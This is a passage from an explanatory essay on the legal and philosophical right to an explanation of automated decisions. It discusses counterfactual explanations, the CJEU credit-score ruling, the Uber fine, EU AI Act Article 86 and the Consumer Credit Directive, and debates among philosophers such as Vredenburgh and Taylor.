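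This procedure partly addresses the expert's worry about false explanations. CK may never see the list of other people's scores, but a judge could use it to check the company's explanation on her behalf. But she depends on officials who are willing and able to check, and the city authorities had accepted the "equal weighting" explanation. Few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for as long as this one took. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favor and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then had to return to Vienna.

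### How software finds a counterfactual

The court's suggestion resembles a method that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017. A program searches for an altered version of the applicant's data that the model would approve and that is as close as possible to the real data. To do this it needs a measure of distance. A common one is

*D*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*′ₖ − *x*ₖ| / *s*ₖ,

where *x*ₖ is the applicant's real value for input *k*, *x*′ₖ is the altered value, and *s*ₖ is how much that input typically varies between applicants. Without the division by *s*ₖ, the program would treat one extra dollar of income as equal to one extra year of credit history.

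The hypothetical bank from the previous section refused a man who scored 480 points and needed 600. He earned $40,000, had borrowed 80 per cent of his card limits and had two years of credit history. Suppose the bank measures typical variation by the median gap between an applicant and the middle applicant, which is $30,000 for income, 20 percentage points for card use and 4 years for history. It could instead use the standard deviation, which gives more weight to extreme cases. The standard deviation is 25 percentage points for card use, 5 years for history and $60,000 for income, where a few very high earners raise it.

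| Change that would raise his score to 600 | Distance using the median gap | Distance using the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Earn $120,000 more | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Have 12 more years of credit history | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Clear his cards and have 4 more years of history | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The program's explanation would be that he needed 12 more years of credit history if it used the median gap, or an income of $160,000 if it used the standard deviation. Both explanations are true, but paying off his cards and waiting four years, probably the most realistic plan, comes last on both measures because the formula doesn't account for how hard each change would be for him. The CJEU didn't specify a measure of distance, so the company can choose one.

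### Which errors a counterfactual reveals

A poorly chosen counterfactual is inconvenient for someone who wants to know how to get a loan next time, but it can prevent someone from showing that the refusal was wrong. Huang and Grote examine whether counterfactuals help people contest fully automated decisions. They ask only whether a person would learn enough to justify a review, which requires less information than getting the decision reversed.

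Counterfactuals can be powerful evidence of discrimination if the person receives the right one. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom a model rejected but would have accepted if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. A program that looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision might report the missing year but not race. They argue that Kenji should still be able to rely on the fact about race, however the program measures the size of a change, because an employer shouldn't reject him for it. A single counterfactual is unlikely to give him both useful advice, which concerns things he can change, and evidence of discrimination, which usually concerns things he can't.

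Checking one trait at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were changed. With ten yes-or-no traits, there would be 1,023 combinations of changes to check. And if the model relies on a stand-in for race, such as postcode, changing the applicant's recorded race might have no effect.

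Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to prove a case. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was at the center of a lawsuit over personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skill service jobs. A counterfactual could have confirmed that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have needed to show that his illness lowered his result and that it didn't affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support him, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have no such evidence.

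A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about one person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns from a counterfactual that the prediction would have been different if he weren't vegan. That reasoning makes sense for most people, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the usual link between diet and fatigue doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual helps him because he knows about iron, anemia and his own condition. A patient who didn't know these things would probably accept the prediction.

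Counterfactuals are a poor way to find mistakes in the data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its system has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. She will spot the mistake if the bank tells her that a ratio below a certain figure would have got her the loan and she knows hers is already lower, but not if it tells her that she needed a larger deposit. Huang and Grote propose that the bank show her its record and ask whether it is correct. Under the CJEU's reading, she can already demand her data, but she has to think to ask for it.

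They also propose letting people query the model themselves. Kenji could check what would have happened if he were white, and Aisha could enter her correct ratio. The company would no longer choose the counterfactual. Companies would have to limit the number of queries, since with enough results someone could copy the model or infer private information about other people.

Many people also wouldn't know what to ask. Behm might not have realized that his disorder was relevant to a personality test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest that case workers with legal and statistical knowledge help people choose their questions. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, and that better-off applicants might use what they learned to game the system. They don't settle how much cost is acceptable.

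Regulators could adopt the two parts of the proposal separately. A lender's software can rescore an application almost immediately, so letting each refused applicant ask ten or twenty questions should cost little. That would be enough for Aisha and Kenji. Case workers are more expensive, so regulators could reserve them for decisions with higher stakes than a phone contract.

### Evidence that a decision was wrong

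Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set a higher standard than Huang and Grote. They ask what would show that a lender should, by its own criteria, reverse a refusal, and prove that counterfactuals, LIME and a related method called Anchors can't show this, even when combined with sound human intuition.

For example, a counterfactual might show that the model would approve someone almost identical to the refused applicant. If the two people should get the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them, but its mistake may be approving the other person. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances. That seems backward, but it shows only that the model's estimates are off somewhere near her case. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so the lender can admit the flaw and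 still defend its refusal.

They propose three kinds of evidence that would count for more. One comes from the fact that a lender can usually train many models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose that 70 out of 100 such models would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve her. Either 70 or 30 of them are wrong about her, depending on whether her data justify approval or refusal, so a lender that picked a model at random had at least a 30 per cent chance of picking one that was wrong about her.

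Lenders could report this figure, and a high one would be a good reason for a person to review the case. But a figure of 30 per cent doesn't mean the refusal has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. If the applicant's data justify refusal, the refusal was correct, no matter how many other models would have approved her.

The other two kinds are more familiar. An applicant could prove that the lender used false information, such as a court record belonging to someone with the same name, and test whether the correct information would have changed the result. She could also present relevant facts the model never considered, just as a student accused of cheating by software might produce old drafts and the document's version history.

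Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all three. They accept that this would be costly for companies and might expose trade secrets, but they question whether a company should automate a decision if it can't support people who want to contest it. The CJEU didn't go this far, and its suggestion that a counterfactual could be enough weighs against their reading. The mathematical result is convincing, but it only concerns mistaken predictions. Kenji can object that the model rejected him because of his race without having to show that he would have been good at the job.

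There may be a wider gap between the law and the technical research. According to *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post on the ruling, a 2026 review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most academic work meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so.

### Explanation or justification

Górski thinks that a technical explanation is the wrong thing to give consumers. He calls it a "regulatory fiction", because a company can comply with the law on paper without telling people anything they can use. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and the reasons that support it. A judge, for example, has to set out the facts and the law and show how they lead to her decision, but she doesn't have to describe the brain activity behind it. A Polish judge who relies on an expert can't simply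 write that the expert decided the case, and Górski argues that a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit agency's score either.

Górski also cites research, some of it his own, in which people saw the output of explanation tools. Lawyers were shown text with the words that most influenced the model highlighted. They were used to working with facts, evidence and chains of argument, and were unsure what to make of the highlighting. Górski wants lenders to give consumers an explanation closer to a legal argument, with the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and the reasoning that connects them. European guidelines on automated decisions already ask companies to say why they consider the data they use to be pertinent, and Górski notes that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification.

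CK's case shows the appeal of this idea. She might have learned from a counterfactual that she would have got the contract with a different address. But to justify the refusal, the company would have had to explain why her address suggested that she couldn't pay €10 a month, and it might have struggled to do that.

But the comparison with judges is imperfect, because a model's output doesn't depend on reasons that an employee writes afterward. A judge is supposed to decide on the basis of the reasons she gives, and a higher court can overturn her if they are bad. If the model refused CK because of her address and the company sent her a well-argued letter about her payment history, she would be worse off than with a crude but true counterfactual. The CJEU's requirement to explain what the company "actually applied" rules out such a letter. Górski expects staff to use technical methods and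 then present the results in a useful form. He also suggests that language models could draft the justifications, though he acknowledges that they can state false information as fact. A company should therefore have to give both a faithful explanation and a justification.

### Enforcement and proposed changes

Courts and regulators have begun to apply these rules. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that in November 2025 a German administrative court told SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated particular people's scores. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on the right to an explanation, covering how general and individual explanations differ and how trade secrets can limit the right. But in a survey by the same authority, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask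 for human intervention in an automated decision.

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), an account of the case by CNIL, the French data protection authority, emphasizes that no human took part in these decisions.

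Explanation was a secondary issue, though the Dutch authority also found that Uber hadn't adequately informed drivers about the automated decisions. PPC Land notes that the authority didn't say how much of the fine was for this. It adds that, on the authority's reading, a company doesn't meet its duty to inform drivers just by telling them it has deactivated their accounts. That doesn't settle how much detail a driver can demand under Article 15 after losing an account. The two findings are closely connected for a driver suspended for suspected fraud, because he could hardly persuade a human reviewer that the software was wrong if he didn't know which trips had looked suspicious.

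Uber has appealed. The company called the fine disproportionate and said that its policies include human reviews, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

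Article 22 may soon change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. A company could meet those conditions even if a human could have made the decision. People would find it harder to object to automation as such, so they would depend more on being able to understand and contest the result. The change also matters for explanations, because Article 15(1)(h) uses Article 22 to define the decisions it covers.

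The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on the GDPR amendments on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EU institutions will negotiate with each other next. Until a new text takes effect, companies must follow the current Article 22 as the CJEU has interpreted it.

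## Are people owed an explanation?

The EU may soon narrow its right to an explanation, and the CFPB has already withdrawn its guidance on how the American duty to explain applies to complex models. How much this matters depends partly on whether people have a moral claim to an explanation that the law should respect. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), argues that they do, and much of the later debate responds to her.

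### Vredenburgh's argument

She begins with Josef K., the protagonist of Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge or the rules of the court. Her argument applies to any opaque institution, whether or not it uses AI. Her modern example is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why.

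Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from another philosopher, T. M. Scanlon. On this account, a right limits what decision-makers may do. Such limits are a burden, so anyone who proposes one has to show that it is worth having. Her case has four premises:

1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy" when they deal with powerful institutions they can't avoid.
2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest.
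3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives would.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.

Informed self-advocacy includes recourse and contestation, but also having a say in what the rules are. In 2017, for example, the US communications regulator asked for public comments on whether to repeal its net neutrality rules. Someone who had never heard of net neutrality could have answered yes or no, but her answer wouldn't have reflected her interests unless somebody had explained the rules and the reasons for them.

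This interest is weighty because officials in large organisations, where some people have authority over others and knowledge of the rules is scattered among many employees, can make decisions for bad reasons without anyone noticing. That might be tolerable if people could go elsewhere, but they can't easily do so when an institution is non-voluntary, which for Vredenburgh means that it has coercive power they can't escape or distributes goods they can't reasonably do without. A bank can be non-voluntary in this sense even though no law forces anyone to borrow. She argues that punishment is legitimate only if people had a chance to obey the rules, and that competition is fair only if everyone is about equally able to find out what counts towards success.

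Institutions must give explanations, and not just evidence that something went wrong, because people often can't object to a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, never got an explanation. He found out from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint, but most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family. Vredenburgh also gives the example of employers who check credit scores because they think a good score shows that someone is trustworthy, which is doubtful. An applicant who learns only that her credit score counted against her probably won't know what the employer took it to show, so she can't object that the inference is weak.

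### Rules and reasons, but not the working

The premise about cost is the hardest to defend. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, while a detailed one may be useless to anyone who can't afford an expert. Institutions could tailor explanations to each person, but that would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes requiring a general description of the rules and free access to experts who can help people use it.

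The institution would have to give its main reasons for the rules and say what generally produces the outcome they are meant to select for, such as which habits help people repay loans. It wouldn't have to show how a program processed one person's data. Vredenburgh distinguishes her proposal from the counterfactual explanations that the CJEU suggested.

An Australian program for detecting welfare overpayments shows how a general description can be enough. It spread a person's annual income evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first six months, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other six. The program would count $1,000 of income in every fortnight of the year and might demand repayment. Once she knows the rule, she can see the mistake without an explanation of her own debt notice.

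The hypothetical bank from earlier sections would have to disclose that it scores income, card use and length of credit history, and say why it considers each relevant. It wouldn't have to tell the refused man that he scored 480. This is close to the opposite of the American duty, which covers the factors in the applicant's own case but not why they count.

Vredenburgh's version seems to require too little disclosure to catch errors that affect one person. A woman whose file still lists a debt she has paid off would learn only that the bank considers debt, which she could have guessed. The free experts could notice patterns across many cases, but that wouldn't reveal a single wrong record. In Indiana, before the state automated its welfare system, people denied benefits for "failure to cooperate" could call a caseworker and find out which document or signature was missing. A caseworker can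 tell them this only if she can see how the office applied the rule to their file, which is more than Vredenburgh requires institutions to disclose.

Some models are too complex for any short description to be accurate. When the stakes are high and an institution uses such a model to distribute harms or entitlements, Vredenburgh would rule out an opaque procedure that leaves people unable to learn how to satisfy the rules. For other benefits, she would accept a more abstract explanation, and the free expert could be an AI system. She treats credit as an entitlement and a single job application as a lower-stakes decision. Even for credit, a bank would owe applicants a less personalized explanation in a country where lenders had to use several different scoring models, because any one model's score would matter less.

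### Does the right ask too much?

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor (2023) accepts that explanations would be valuable but doubts that people have a right to them. One of her objections is that a useful explanation usually identifies something that made a difference to the decision, and it isn't clear that anyone can reliably extract this from the most complex models.

Taylor also argues that people often need reasons, and that a model has no more reasons for its decisions than a cloud has for raining. If a bank refuses someone a mortgage because she lacks a long loan history, she may want to know why that matters. Perhaps a long history shows that a borrower is responsible, or is merely more common among wealthy people. Requiring one looks less fair in the second case.

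Even if the model has no reasons, the bank's staff had reasons for deciding what it should predict, which data to use and where to set the pass mark, and they can defend those choices. Taylor considers this reply and answers that companies usually keep such reasons hidden. That's true, but a right to explanation would change it. It is harder to give reasons for a pattern that the model found without anybody choosing it, because the bank may be able to say only that the pattern predicts default.

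Taylor's third objection is that the right would subject institutions to scrutiny "far beyond what was ever applied to actuaries, bank managers, and the like". She acknowledges that a strong enough moral case could justify this, but thinks the burden makes the right harder to establish. As Vredenburgh pointed out in her earlier paper, however, many institutions already have to explain themselves. British employers, for example, must give reasons for a dismissal when an employee who is legally entitled to them asks, and American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit. The scrutiny would therefore be new for some industries, but not for consumer credit in the United States.

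Taylor would rather judge automated systems by their outcomes. If a model consistently favors the rich, that is enough to object to it, however it works. This is a good way to find discrimination, as the earlier example of the ten-point rule suggests, but it does little for the woman with the paid-off debt. Taylor accepts that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes could protect individual autonomy. Her example of Britain's automated exam grades in 2020 also suggests that people need to know the rules as well as the results. The formula used schools' expected performance, which lowered the grades of students from weaker schools. Students could object to that as unfair even if the grades were accurate on average.

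In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) consider several versions of the right, including a right to have a particular decision explained and a right to a general account of the whole system. They argue that the plausible versions are unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from them. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions elsewhere in science policy. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

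The objection that few people need an explanation is weaker than it seems, because nobody knows in advance who those people are. If a lender refuses 100,000 people a year and one in a hundred of those refusals rests on an error that only the applicant could spot, the lender has to explain its decision to all 100,000 to reach the thousand who need it. That could still be worthwhile if each explanation is a short letter, but probably not if each takes an hour of a caseworker's time. The dispute therefore depends on how common such errors are and how much it costs a lender to produce a true explanation, which are empirical questions.

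Requiring explanations might also make decisions worse. Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) argue that an explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is true and they can check it. They argue that these demands conflict with accuracy in what they call open-ended environments, where decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. An investor judging an unusual start-up might do worse if she could use only criteria she could state and defend beforehand. They find a similar trade-off in AI systems and conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to explanation, though legality, fairness or trust can still justify detailed explanations in particular settings. The objection seems weaker for consumer lending than for choosing start-ups, since lenders know fairly well what they are trying to predict and can later see who repaid.

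### Trusting experts instead

Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo argued in 2025 that most people couldn't make real use of explanations of algorithmic decisions. According to Huang and Grote's summary (Grote co-wrote both papers), interpreting such explanations correctly requires statistical literacy and knowledge of the field. Grote and Paulo prefer a system closer to how countries regulate medicine, in which independent institutions establish that a model is safe. Experts would document, test and monitor the model, and the public would be assured that they had done this properly.

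People already rely on experts without an explanation. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) gives the example of a bridge, which people cross because they trust engineers, not because anyone has explained the structure to them. Many people also wouldn't use a right to an explanation. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) points out that very few ordinary users have asked companies for their personal data. It predicts that even fewer will ask for explanations, which may arrive too late to help.

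But an engineer and a pedestrian both want a bridge to stay up, while a bank may profit from a rule that treats some applicants badly. A bridge also either holds for everyone or fails visibly, whereas a credit model can pass every expert test and still be wrong about thousands of people, each of whom sees only her own refusal. Huang and Grote accept that ordinary people must rely on experts to judge a model's overall reliability, but object that individuals lose their agency if expert assurance replaces explanations altogether.

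Relying on experts doesn't remove the need for explanations either. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) argues that the public doesn't need to know how an AI system works, only that people with the right skills, resources and authority are examining it. But it also argues that an organisation shouldn't use AI in a decision if it can't explain to the relevant experts how the system reached its output, and that the public should still be able to challenge the system, including in court. Vredenburgh answers Grote and Paulo differently, with free experts who would work for the applicant. Providing them would be expensive. Even without them, an applicant's inability to interpret a credit model wouldn't justify withholding an explanation, because people who can't interpret a credit model usually can't interpret a tax assessment either, and we still expect the tax office to give reasons.

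### Other grounds for a right

Several philosophers agree that institutions owe people something but think that self-advocacy is the wrong basis for it, or only part of the basis. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers have "duties of consideration" toward the people they decide about. These duties concern both what a decision-maker believes about someone and how it acts toward her, and using an opaque system sometimes violates them. On this view, a lender might wrong an applicant by following a score it doesn't understand, even if she never asks for an explanation and couldn't use one. Grote and Paulo's objection therefore has less force. But this view also makes it less clear that the lender has to tell her anything, since it might fulfil its duty by understanding the model. A defender of opaque models could also argue that an accurate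 score takes better account of her circumstances than a crude rule that the lender understands.

According to Huang and Grote, Samuel Dishaw (2025) also looks for a deeper foundation and holds that justifying an algorithmic decision means giving the reasons for that particular decision. This requires more of institutions than Vredenburgh's general rules do, so her worry about cost applies more strongly. But it would serve the woman with the paid-off debt better, because the bank would have to mention the debt to justify refusing her.

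Seth Lazar's argument about political power, as Taylor presents it, is that automated decisions intensify existing power relations, so the people who authorize that power must be able to tell whether institutions are using it legitimately. This gives a benefits agency a strong reason to publish and defend its rules. The argument applies less well to a private car lender, and it doesn't clearly entitle a refused applicant to a letter explaining the decision, because the explanation it calls for is owed to citizens in general.

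Other arguments appeal to trust or consent. *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (Kim and Routledge, 2021) defends a right based on trust. *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* (Lui, Lamb and Durodola, 2025) argues that an applicant's informed consent is incomplete unless she can get an explanation afterwards. But consent is a weak foundation for anyone who needs a loan and faces similar terms everywhere, and *Enslaving the Algorithm* notes that people usually give it by accepting privacy policies they haven't read. Vredenburgh's argument has an advantage here because it applies to institutions people can't avoid and doesn't assume that they freely agreed to anything.

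Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that the duty should instead be for a system to help people understand why its decision is correct. They say this serves fairness, trust and people's ability to contest decisions at least as well as showing how the system works. The proposal resembles Górski's and has the same weakness, since a good case for refusing someone may have little to do with why the model refused her.

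### A loan officer and a model

Human decision-makers can be opaque too. In a 2019 paper, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people overestimate how transparent human reasoning is and therefore hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. They would apply the same standard to both. People normally justify their actions by giving reasons and don't have to describe what happened in their brains, so an algorithm's explanation shouldn't have to describe its internal workings. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that algorithms should sometimes meet a higher standard of transparency than people.

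Suppose a self-employed gardener asks two banks for a car loan. At one, a loan officer reads her file and refuses. At the other, a model gives her 585 points when she needs 600. Both banks say they refused because her income is irregular.

The case for a single standard looks strong at first. The officer may sincerely believe he refused the gardener because of her income when he was actually put off by her accent, and neither he nor his manager can inspect his brain to find out. If his stated reason is good enough for her, the other bank shouldn't have to send her a description of every calculation in its model, which she couldn't use anyway.

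But the model's reason is easier to check than the officer's. The second bank can give its model the same application with a steadier income and see whether the score rises above 600. It can do this thousands of times, changing one detail or several. The first bank can't ask its officer to read the file again as if he had never seen it. It can compare his decisions on similar applicants, but there may be too few to reveal a pattern. Vredenburgh also thinks the rules for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, because software can explain an algorithm's decisions cheaply.

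A flawed model also does more damage than a flawed officer. If the officer is unfair to self-employed people, he might harm a few dozen applicants a year, and the gardener could try another branch. The model decides for every branch, so she would get the same answer at all of them.

An advantage of the officer is that the gardener can talk to him. If she shows him a contract for regular work that starts in May, he may change his mind. The contract can't affect the model's score if the application form has no place for it, so the second bank would need a person with the authority to overrule the score. But the officer might be too stubborn to change his mind or too busy to see her.

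The best answer seems to be that both banks should give the gardener specific and true reasons, and that the bank with the model should also have to test whether its stated reasons match the model's behavior. The extra requirement is fair because that bank can run such tests and its mistakes affect more people. This approach keeps the sensible part of Zerilli's view, that nobody needs an account of how a decision-maker works internally, and still uses the main advantage that models have over people.

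Many lenders combine the two, with an officer who sees the score and makes the final decision. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) favors arrangements in which people use AI as support and do more than check its output, because they can then explain the decision even if the system is opaque. This works only if the officer really decides and wants to know why the score is low. Harvard's D3 research institute describes an experiment in which participants dealing with loans avoided AI explanations that might have revealed discrimination. How much they avoided them depended on their incentives, but this difference almost vanished when the researchers replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details. An officer with a sales target might likewise prefer not to ask why an applicant's score is low.

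### A right to reasons in British credit

A law could avoid the double standard by requiring reasons for every refusal, whether the decision was made by a person, a computer or a person using a computer. Holli Sargeant, in *Mind the Gap* (2026), a post on Oxford's law faculty blog, proposes such a "technology-neutral" rule for consumer credit in the United Kingdom, where refused applicants generally have no right to reasons. Her model is the American adverse action notice.

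The UK's version of the GDPR used to give British applicants some protection when a decision was solely automated. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, replaces that part of the law. It defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", but leaves open what counts as meaningful. Sargeant fears that lenders will add a token human reviewer to escape the rules.

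The Act also reserves its strongest protections for decisions that use "special category" data, such as health or ethnicity. But a model can discriminate through ordinary data that stand in for these traits. According to Sargeant, the government acknowledged that the changes could lead to discrimination but thought the economic benefits justified the risk. The Act still lets people ask for human intervention and contest a decision. Sargeant objects that they may get only general information, when they need an explanation of their own case to do either.

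A technology-neutral right would remove the incentive to add a token reviewer, because the lender would owe reasons with or without one. At least within consumer credit, it also answers Karlan and Kugelberg's complaint that supporters of a right to explanation single out automated decisions. Lui and colleagues report new evidence that the public would like a right to an explanation when a credit application fails.

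The proposal adds to Taylor's worry about cost, since lenders would also have to explain their human staff's decisions. The American experience suggests they could manage, but it also shows how much a law can leave open when it requires "specific" reasons. British lawmakers would have to decide how a lender picks the main reasons from hundreds of factors and whether it must say why those factors matter, as Vredenburgh would require. Sargeant wants credit systems to be "explainable by design", but she doesn't say in her post how accurate the reasons must be or whether a lender has to abandon a model that can't supply them.

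Identical duties also wouldn't protect everyone equally. A regulator could check the second bank's letter to the gardener by rerunning the model, but it would mostly have to trust that the loan officer's letter was accurate.

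## Two recent statutes: the EU AI Act and Colorado's 2026 law

The EU and Colorado have each passed a law that partly establishes the technology-neutral right that Sargeant wants. Both laws cover decisions that people make with help from AI, and both extend beyond credit to jobs, education and public benefits. The EU law will also require developers to test their systems. Colorado had a law with similar duties but has replaced it with one that mostly requires disclosure.

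### Article 86, clause by clause

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act gave people no right to an explanation. According to *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), from the Dutch research program AlgoSoc, the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most wrong decisions, and existing law to provide a remedy for the rest. Górski notes that lawmakers added the right, now in Article 86, late in the drafting process. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the current wording.

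The right in Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system. That is a much lower threshold than the GDPR's right to an explanation, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A recruiter who considers a score before rejecting someone has probably made a decision on the basis of the score. But the Act doesn't define how much the output has to matter, and a recruiter who claims to have ignored it could argue that Article 86 doesn't apply.

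Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include those used in hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. It excludes one listed category, critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply. Developers can argue that a listed system isn't high-risk because it only performs a minor task, such as preparing files for a human assessment. AlgoSoc's article warns that they may use this exemption to escape their duties. That seems less likely for software that scores job applicants, because the Act treats any listed system that profiles people as high-risk.

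The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. A court would decide whether the effect was significant enough, but under the wording, her own view of the harm also counts.

If she meets these conditions, the deployer must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". To explain the system's role, an employer might say that software ranked 300 applicants and a recruiter read the top 40 applications. The main elements cover the whole decision, including any human part, so if the recruiter rejected someone for a low score and the lack of a driving license, the employer should mention both.

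It is less clear whether the employer also has to explain why the score was low. The GDPR refers to the "logic involved" in a decision, and Article 86 doesn't, so an employer could argue that it only has to say that there was a score and that it counted. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer groups, argues that the CJEU's ruling on CK's credit score should guide the reading of Article 86 too. In that ruling, the court based what people needed to know on what they needed to do with the information. Reading Article 86 the same way is more sensible, since an applicant can't do much if she learns only that a computer gave her 41 points.

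EU or national law can create exceptions to Article 86, which applies only where no other EU law already provides the right to an explanation. So someone rejected by software without any human involvement normally has to rely on the GDPR. Article 86 matters most when a person took part in the decision. AlgoSoc's article gives the example of a public body whose software picks out suspected fraudsters for officials to investigate. Article 86 may also help when a system affects people without processing personal data, which the GDPR doesn't cover.

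This division is awkward for people who want an explanation, because they often can't tell whether a person reviewed their file. The practical answer is to cite both laws in one letter and let the company work out which applies.

### What developers must tell deployers

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act also concern transparency, but neither requires anyone to inform the affected person. Article 13 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly. Developers must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, resist trusting it too much, and disregard or reverse its output.

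The three articles depend on one another. An employer that buys its screening software can't explain a score under Article 86 unless the vendor has provided the means to do so under Article 13. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that developers attach to each explanation a card that includes the explanation's limits. The employer could use the card to write its answer to the applicant. A lender's card could warn, for example, that comparing the applicant with a different group would have changed the main reasons given.

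### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before, the EU changed the timetable through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The proposal to amend the GDPR is a separate law in the same package.

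The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. Those sections contain Articles 13 and 14, along with the developers' testing duties and the duty to tell people that a deployer is using AI on them. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX. The Omnibus didn't postpone that chapter, so on a literal reading the right has applied since 2 August 2026.

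However, the right only concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are among those postponed. Even if the list in Annex III, which Article 86 refers to and which is already published, is enough to identify those systems today, Article 111(2) limits who is bound. For high-risk systems on the market before the postponed rules start on 2 December 2027, the Act applies to developers and deployers only if the design changes significantly on or after that date, with narrow exceptions. Every hiring or credit system in use today falls into this group. So although Article 86 is formally in force, it is hard to see whom it binds at present.

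The same provision will limit the right after 2027. An employer that bought screening software in 2026 could keep using it without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, as long as the design stayed the same. The Omnibus's preamble extends this to new copies of the same model. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply. Vendors often retrain models on new data, and if that doesn't count as a significant change, the right could have little practical effect for years.

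### A separate right for borrowers

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) gives people who apply for consumer credit a right to an explanation without having to wait for the AI Act. It applies from 20 November 2026 and covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, though not mortgages. Under Article 18(8), an applicant has a right to human intervention if the lender's assessment of her creditworthiness involved automated processing of personal data. She can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

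The word "involved" extends this right to cases where a loan officer consults a score and then makes up his own mind, which the GDPR's right would not cover. The directive also puts the duty on the lender, the company the borrower dealt with. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so it will probably add little for these loans.

The right is stronger than the American one because it covers the lender's logic and a review of the decision. It is weaker because it leaves the form of the explanation open, while Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons. EU directives also take effect through national laws, so the details may vary by country.

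### Which explanation methods fit the Act?

To comply with Article 86, a company has to choose a method for producing explanations. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) ranks ten post-hoc methods by how well they suit the Act. The researchers scored each method out of five on seven properties, based on the research literature. ChatGPT produced the first scores, and the researchers revised every one. A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each article of the Act requires.

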